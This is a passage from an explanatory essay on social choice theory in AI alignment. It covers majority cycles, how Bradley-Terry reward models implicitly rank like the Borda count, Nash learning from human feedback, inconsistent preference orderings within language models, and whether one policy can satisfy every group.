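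Like a supermajority rule, this proposal avoids cycles by leaving some questions undecided. If the hospital committee's three members still held their original rankings after learning everything relevant, the AI would have no shared wish to act on, and the hospital would still have to give out the doses. The proposal is much more useful if idealisation brings people's views closer together. The Deliberative Polls give some reason to doubt that it does, because agreement on a first choice often fell after people had learned more. However, people learn far less in a weekend of discussion than everything relevant.

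A person may also have more than one set of idealised wishes. Their priorities may differ depending on whether they first learn how much the worst-off patients suffer or how many years of life other patients could gain. The designers would then have to choose how the AI should idealise people, and that choice might determine whether people's idealised wishes agree.

### Choices that come before the vote

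Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, makes a broader objection to this approach in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), arguing that society has no single combined moral view for an AI to discover. Designers have to decide whose views count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. They cannot leave these decisions to the AI, since an AI that consults people about whom to include must already know whom to consult. Baum adds that designers who program an AI with a moral theory face similar questions, such as whether it should count future generations.

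The systems above differed in whose choices they counted and what people could express. Moral Machine counted anyone who visited its website. The constitution project used a sample that matched American adults in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Moral Machine's dilemmas included the victims' gender and profession, which Noothigattu and colleagues admit may be inappropriate grounds for deciding who dies. The dilemmas left out the probability and severity of injuries, so people who cared about those couldn't show it.

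Baum later warned, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), that people could also bias an AI by changing the values that society holds. A rule that rewards honesty doesn't protect against this, because people persuaded by a campaign will report their new values honestly.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish combining different people's views from combining the moral considerations that bear on a single decision, two tasks that these systems often merge. Their example is an automated moderator deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child who is still alive today, but it is also an important record of the horrors of war. Somebody has to weigh her dignity against the picture's historical value even if everyone involved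 has the same opinion.

If the platform asks its users to vote on whether to remove the photograph, each user does this weighing privately. If it asks them how much dignity and history matter in general, the platform weighs the two using its own formula. Baum and Slavkovik therefore argue that consulting the public moves the problem of weighing moral considerations without solving it, and can make it harder to see. In Noothigattu's system, the fitted models do the weighing, and they assume that the moral importance of a crash is a sum of separate features. Such a sum cannot represent the view that running a red light matters only when the other group is crossing legally.

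These earlier choices seem to affect the results more than cycles do. In Feffer and colleagues' example, no cycle is possible, because 70 per cent of people share one consistent ranking. Yet the minority wins anywhere from none to 30 per cent of the disputed cases, depending on the method and on whether people are honest. In the Moral Machine models, by contrast, cycles can affect at most about one triple in twenty. The comparison is incomplete because nobody has counted cycles in the Habermas Machine's elections. A cycle could also matter a great deal to a group that has one. A designer who worries only about cycles can remove them by averaging everyone's weights, but this also decides, without the designer considering it, how much influence minorities have.

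Huang and colleagues have published their votes and code, so anyone can measure the effect of at least one such choice. This would mean ranking the 275 statements by overall agreement instead of agreement within each group, selecting the same number of ideas, and counting how many of the constitution's principles change.

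## Cycles in the human feedback used to train language models

Companies that train chatbots also turn many people's judgments into scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

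Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(x) is the score of response x, the probability that a rater prefers x to another response z is

P(x over z) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(z))].

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

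As with the hospital committee's votes, no set of scores can match a majority cycle, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) rules out r(C) > r(A).

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, also prove the converse, that if there are no ties or cycles, some set of scores matches every majority. They also show that it is enough to check for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Longer cycles contain a cycle of three for the same reason.

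### Which response gets the highest score

Training gives each response a score even when majority preferences form a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if developers sample pairs of responses evenly and have enough data, the scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count.

This happens because training makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates. The Borda count gives the same order because a response earns a point each time someone ranks it above another.

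On the hospital's 100-person panel, 40 people ranked the options ABC, 35 ranked them BCA and 25 ranked them CAB. If A, B and C were responses to a prompt, A would win 52.5 per cent of its comparisons on average, B 55 per cent and C 42.5 per cent. The reward model would therefore favour B, the Borda winner.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 48% |
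| B against C | 75% | 58% |
| C against A | 60% | 43% |

Each prediction is about 17 percentage points too low. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that a narrow majority of the panel prefer B to A, when almost two-thirds prefer A to B.

The result depends on which pairs the raters see. If they compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the model fits that comparison more closely and A gets the highest score. If nobody compares B with C, the scores can match the other two majorities exactly, and C comes first. A developer could make any of the three win by leaving out one comparison, much as the committee's chair could by choosing the order of votes. The result also depends on which responses are listed, because near-copies can change the Borda winner.

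A reward model's ranking can also differ from the majority's when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank three responses ABC and three rank them CAB. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, but A has 7 Borda points to C's 6, so the reward model scores A higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It might be the rater's income, the instructions they received or the day of the week. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. The harm arises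 because each comparison records which response a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, and no cycle is involved.

Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful the responses were and others how harmless, and it detected the conflict between the two aims. Giving more weight to the low end of each range also made the model much less likely to prefer harmful responses to "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. A wide range is a sign that a response divides people, but developers still have to decide whose view to follow.

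### When cycles become almost certain

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable when there are many responses. They assume that each rater's ranking covers all the responses, has no ties, and is an independent draw from the same probability model, the Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight, and its chance of ranking first is proportional to that weight. Each later place is filled in the same way from the responses that remain. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which is the model known as impartial culture.

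If the weights stay within fixed limits and there are at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches certainty very quickly as n grows.

With three raters and equal weights, any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. If we divide the n responses into separate groups of three, the raters' rankings within one group are independent of their rankings within another, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18) to the power of n/3. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 43 per cent with 30 responses and at least 99.7 per cent with 300. Unequal weights change the 1 in 18 figure, but cannot reduce it to zero while they stay within fixed limits.

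The probability of a Condorcet winner also falls as n grows, at roughly the rate known for impartial culture (1/√n for three raters, and closer to 1/n for larger panels of a fixed size). Liu and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner still becomes unlikely when some raters have completely different preferences, as long as more than half follow the model.

The model assumes, somewhat unrealistically, that the number of raters stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Suppose three responses have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Three raters would produce a cycle about 3.3 per cent of the time. But in the population, 60 per cent prefer the first response to the second, 67 per cent prefer the second to the third, and 75 per cent prefer the first to the third. A panel of 1,001 raters would almost never reverse any of these majorities. When the weights differ, the model's cycles come from asking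 too few people, and a company could remove any particular cycle by asking more.

The model also treats every response as a separate option, but many of a chatbot's responses are rewordings of one another. If 300 responses contain only four distinct answers, most of the cycles might be among wordings of the same advice, and it would hardly matter which wording the chatbot used.

Someone who likes one frank answer will probably like other frank answers, but the Luce model does not allow for this. If everyone's rankings were single-peaked on a line from frank to reassuring, a panel with an odd number of raters would have no cycles, however many responses it considered.

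Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few responses and that developers stop training before the chatbot has maximised its score. Their theorem makes cycles a reasonable worry when a small panel judges many different answers, but it does not show how often cycles occur in the data companies use.

### Cycles in actual ratings

Researchers can count majority cycles only if several raters have compared every pair among the same three responses. Preference datasets often lack these comparisons. For example, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training set of HPSv2, a large collection of preferences about AI-generated images, has one rater per comparison.

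Zhu and colleagues also collected data about images, and theirs are more suitable. They recruited ten professional graphic designers and divided them into two groups of five. For each prompt, every designer in a group compared all six pairs of designs from four image generators. The study covered nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each.

Zhu and colleagues found no cycles within any one designer's answers, but the designers kept comparing until their rankings had settled, which may have removed any cycles in their earlier answers. If all five designers in a group had ranked the four images at random, about 21 per cent of prompts would have had a majority cycle. The researchers compared the real answers with random ones on three measures: how far the designers agreed, how decisive their majorities were, and whether the majorities formed cycles. For every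 criterion, the real answers differed from random on at least two of these measures, but cycles may not have been one of them. With only 80 prompts per criterion, chance could move the rate of cycles by nine points in either direction, so a rate slightly below 21 per cent would be weak evidence that the real answers produced fewer cycles than random ones.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analyses 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors talk to two chatbots and choose the better one. Its overall rankings of the 20 models mostly agreed with the site's own, but an analysis based on maximal lotteries found some cycles, including one among three small models. Each pair of models had only about 174 conversations on average, so chance could easily have reversed a close result. Visitors also asked different questions in different conversations, so these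 are cycles among whole chatbots, not among three answers to one prompt.

Researchers have built some data sets to contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a model that can represent cycles, using responses that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The researchers looked for cases where, for example, response A was rated more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A. This produced four sets of 216 to 363 examples. These examples show that switching criteria between comparisons can create a cycle, but not how often raters switch.

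Developers may also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that checks people's labels against a trusted reward model and AI judges. If the labels form a cycle that contradicts the trusted model, the pipeline corrects them or gives them less weight. This is sensible if the cycle comes from careless answers, but if it comes from three groups with different values, the pipeline removes part of a real disagreement from the data. Later counts of cycles in the cleaned data will then be too low.

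Careless answers could account for many of the cycles in a small panel. Suppose all the raters privately agree on the ranking ABC, but each gets a given comparison wrong 20 per cent of the time, about the highest rate in the study of kidney decisions. A panel of three would produce a majority cycle about 9 per cent of the time, and a panel of five about 5 per cent. Researchers would have to ask raters the same questions twice to estimate this error and subtract it. None of the studies above did so, so the share of cycles due to rater error is unknown.

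None of these figures comes from moral prompts either. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains many participants' ratings of chatbot responses, collected to study differences in people's values. The paper turns the ratings into contests between chatbots, counting ratings within five points of each other as ties, and ranks the chatbots with a method related to PageRank, which produces scores whether or not the contests form a cycle. Moral prompts may well produce more cycles than requests for a poster, because people disagree about which considerations matter most, but the available measurements don't show whether they do.

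### Training without a single score

One alternative is to predict the result of each comparison directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, a preference model estimates the probability that a rater would prefer one response to another. Developers then train two language models against each other, rewarding each for responses that raters would probably prefer to the other's. Ideally, training ends in a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its responses.

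For the 100-person panel, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery, which gives A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the chatbot mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

They present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it gives minorities limited protection. In one of their examples, majorities of 53, 52 and 51 per cent prefer response D to three others, and the chatbot always gives D, so the large minorities who prefer another response never get it. In another example, four responses form a cycle and the equilibrium uses only three of them, even though two-thirds of people prefer the excluded response to one that the chatbot gives a third of the time.

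When the chatbot does choose between answers at random, two people who ask the same question can get different moral advice. The same objection applies to a lottery between the hospital's principles.

The method can also require more computing. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 calculations, but comparing every pair takes 4,950. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reduces this cost by giving each response several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, two numbers place each response at a point on a plane, and the strength of the preference for x over z is

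x₁z₂ − x₂z₁.

Three responses spaced evenly around a circle then form a cycle, each beating the next one anticlockwise. The model has to compute each response's position only once, so the main computation grows in proportion to the number of responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) develops this idea by representing the transitive and cyclic parts of people's preferences separately. Its cycles are also artificial, so it is not yet clear how much this flexibility would improve a chatbot trained on feedback from ordinary raters.

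Developers could instead train separate models for different groups. If the panel's three groups each had their own chatbot, each chatbot would give its group's favourite answer and nobody would need to resolve the cycle. But someone would have to decide which groups to recognise, and people who disagreed with most of their group would still be outvoted. A small group would also provide less training data, and separate models can't settle a decision that everyone has to share.

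Personal models learn what each user prefers. They need a lot of information about each person, which raises privacy concerns, and most people will not answer hundreds of questions. People's answers also change from one session to the next, so a personal model may record how someone felt that day. A model that has learned someone's moral views may also keep confirming them, even when other people bear the consequences. For example, a parent who believes in harsh discipline might get advice that supports it even if it is bad for the child.

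In all these methods, someone has chosen how to combine or separate people's preferences. In a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to make such choices deliberately, including whose feedback to collect, what form it should take and how to combine it when people disagree. The Borda result strengthens their case, because a company that trains an ordinary reward model is already using something close to a voting rule, whether or not its developers know it. Using social choice theory openly would not remove the trade-offs between rules, and developers would have to spend time consulting people and defending a choice that some of them dislike. But outsiders could see which rule the company had chosen and object to it.

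### Several orderings inside one language model

A language model's own choices can be inconsistent too. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items two at a time in each of four tasks: which American city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which character from Moral Machine a self-driving car should sacrifice. The researchers repeated every comparison with four wordings and with the items in both orders.

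In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The usual explanation, that the model has one ranking and makes some random errors, does not fit most of the results. If it were right, a model that chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 65 per cent should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than random error would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

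A model can break the rule without its preferences forming a cycle. One that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break it but still prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model makes each choice using one of several consistent rankings, selected at random. The combined choices can then form a cycle even though each one follows a consistent ranking, as happened with the professor whose favourite meeting place depended on the day. The answer to a single question reflects only one of the rankings.

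The researchers fitted this explanation to four-fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ranking, and it improved most on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The results varied widely between models. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had nearly five equally common rankings, while Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one.

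The study does not establish that a model holds several moral outlooks, or that disagreements among its human raters produced them. Gemma 4 31B broke the rule on the moral dilemmas more often than chance would explain, even though the fitted model had only one ranking, so multiple rankings cannot be the whole explanation. Multiple rankings also appeared in the factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Different values would not explain this, and Chawla and colleagues attribute it to confusion about particular cities. They also acknowledge that errors affecting several items at once could look like separate rankings.

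The researchers applied the same method to human votes from Moral Machine. About 59 per cent of the comparisons fitted a ranking that protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Another 26 per cent fitted one that protects doctors and executives and sacrifices children and pregnant women, and the remaining 15 per cent fitted neither. This is a serious moral disagreement, but it is unlikely to produce a cycle. If 59 per cent of people always followed the first ranking, they would win every majority vote and the combined ranking would be theirs. Actual choices are less regular, so the majority could still go against that ranking in close comparisons.

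### Whether one policy can suit every group

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) claim in *Mission Impossible* that this kind of disagreement makes it impossible for one language model to satisfy every group. They suppose that each group judges every possible action in a situation as either acceptable or unacceptable. A model is "universally aligned" if it only takes actions that all groups accept. The model is not allowed to refuse to act. They assume that at least one action is acceptable to one group and unacceptable to another, and conclude that no single policy can be universally aligned.

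The conclusion does not follow from that assumption, because there may be another action that everyone accepts. Suppose one group thinks a chatbot should tell a girl considering abortion that it is murder, and another group finds this answer unacceptable. Both groups might accept an answer that helps her find an older person she trusts. In the moral graph trial, people who disagreed about abortion often agreed on how a chatbot should respond.

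The argument works if, in some situation, no action is acceptable to everybody. Habib and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which each group accepts only one action and no two groups accept the same one. No policy can then satisfy more than one group all the time. They also say that a policy designed to maximise welfare would choose evenly among the actions and so fail every group. But if welfare is the average share of groups that find the action acceptable, always choosing one group's action gives the same welfare and satisfies that group completely. They cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in support, but that theorem is about people misreporting their preferences and does not imply that a policy should choose evenly.

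Their milder version lets groups partly accept one another's actions. Each group gives its own preferred action a value of 1 and every other group's a value of ε, and is satisfied if the average value of what the model does is at least τ. If the model chooses evenly among the preferred actions of N groups, each group gets

ε + (1 − ε)/N.

If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, two groups each get 0.55 and are satisfied, but three groups each get only 0.4 and none are satisfied. If ε is 0.6, with τ still at 0.5, every group is satisfied however many there are. Whether one policy can satisfy everyone therefore depends on how well people tolerate answers they would not have chosen, and we have to ask them to find out.

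Whether a policy can satisfy every group is a different question from whether majority preferences cycle. If 70 per cent of people accept only one answer and 30 per cent accept only another, no policy satisfies both groups, but the majority preference is consistent. The hospital committee's three members, by contrast, might find all three principles acceptable even though their combined rankings form a cycle. Any of the principles would then meet Habib and colleagues' standard, although a majority would prefer another principle to it.

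The comparisons used to train reward models cannot settle the question, because they record which of two responses a rater prefers, not whether the rater finds either one acceptable. Habib and colleagues recommend collecting other kinds of feedback, such as the full set of responses that each person would accept. With such data, developers could look for the prompts on which no response is acceptable to every group, and use one policy for the rest.
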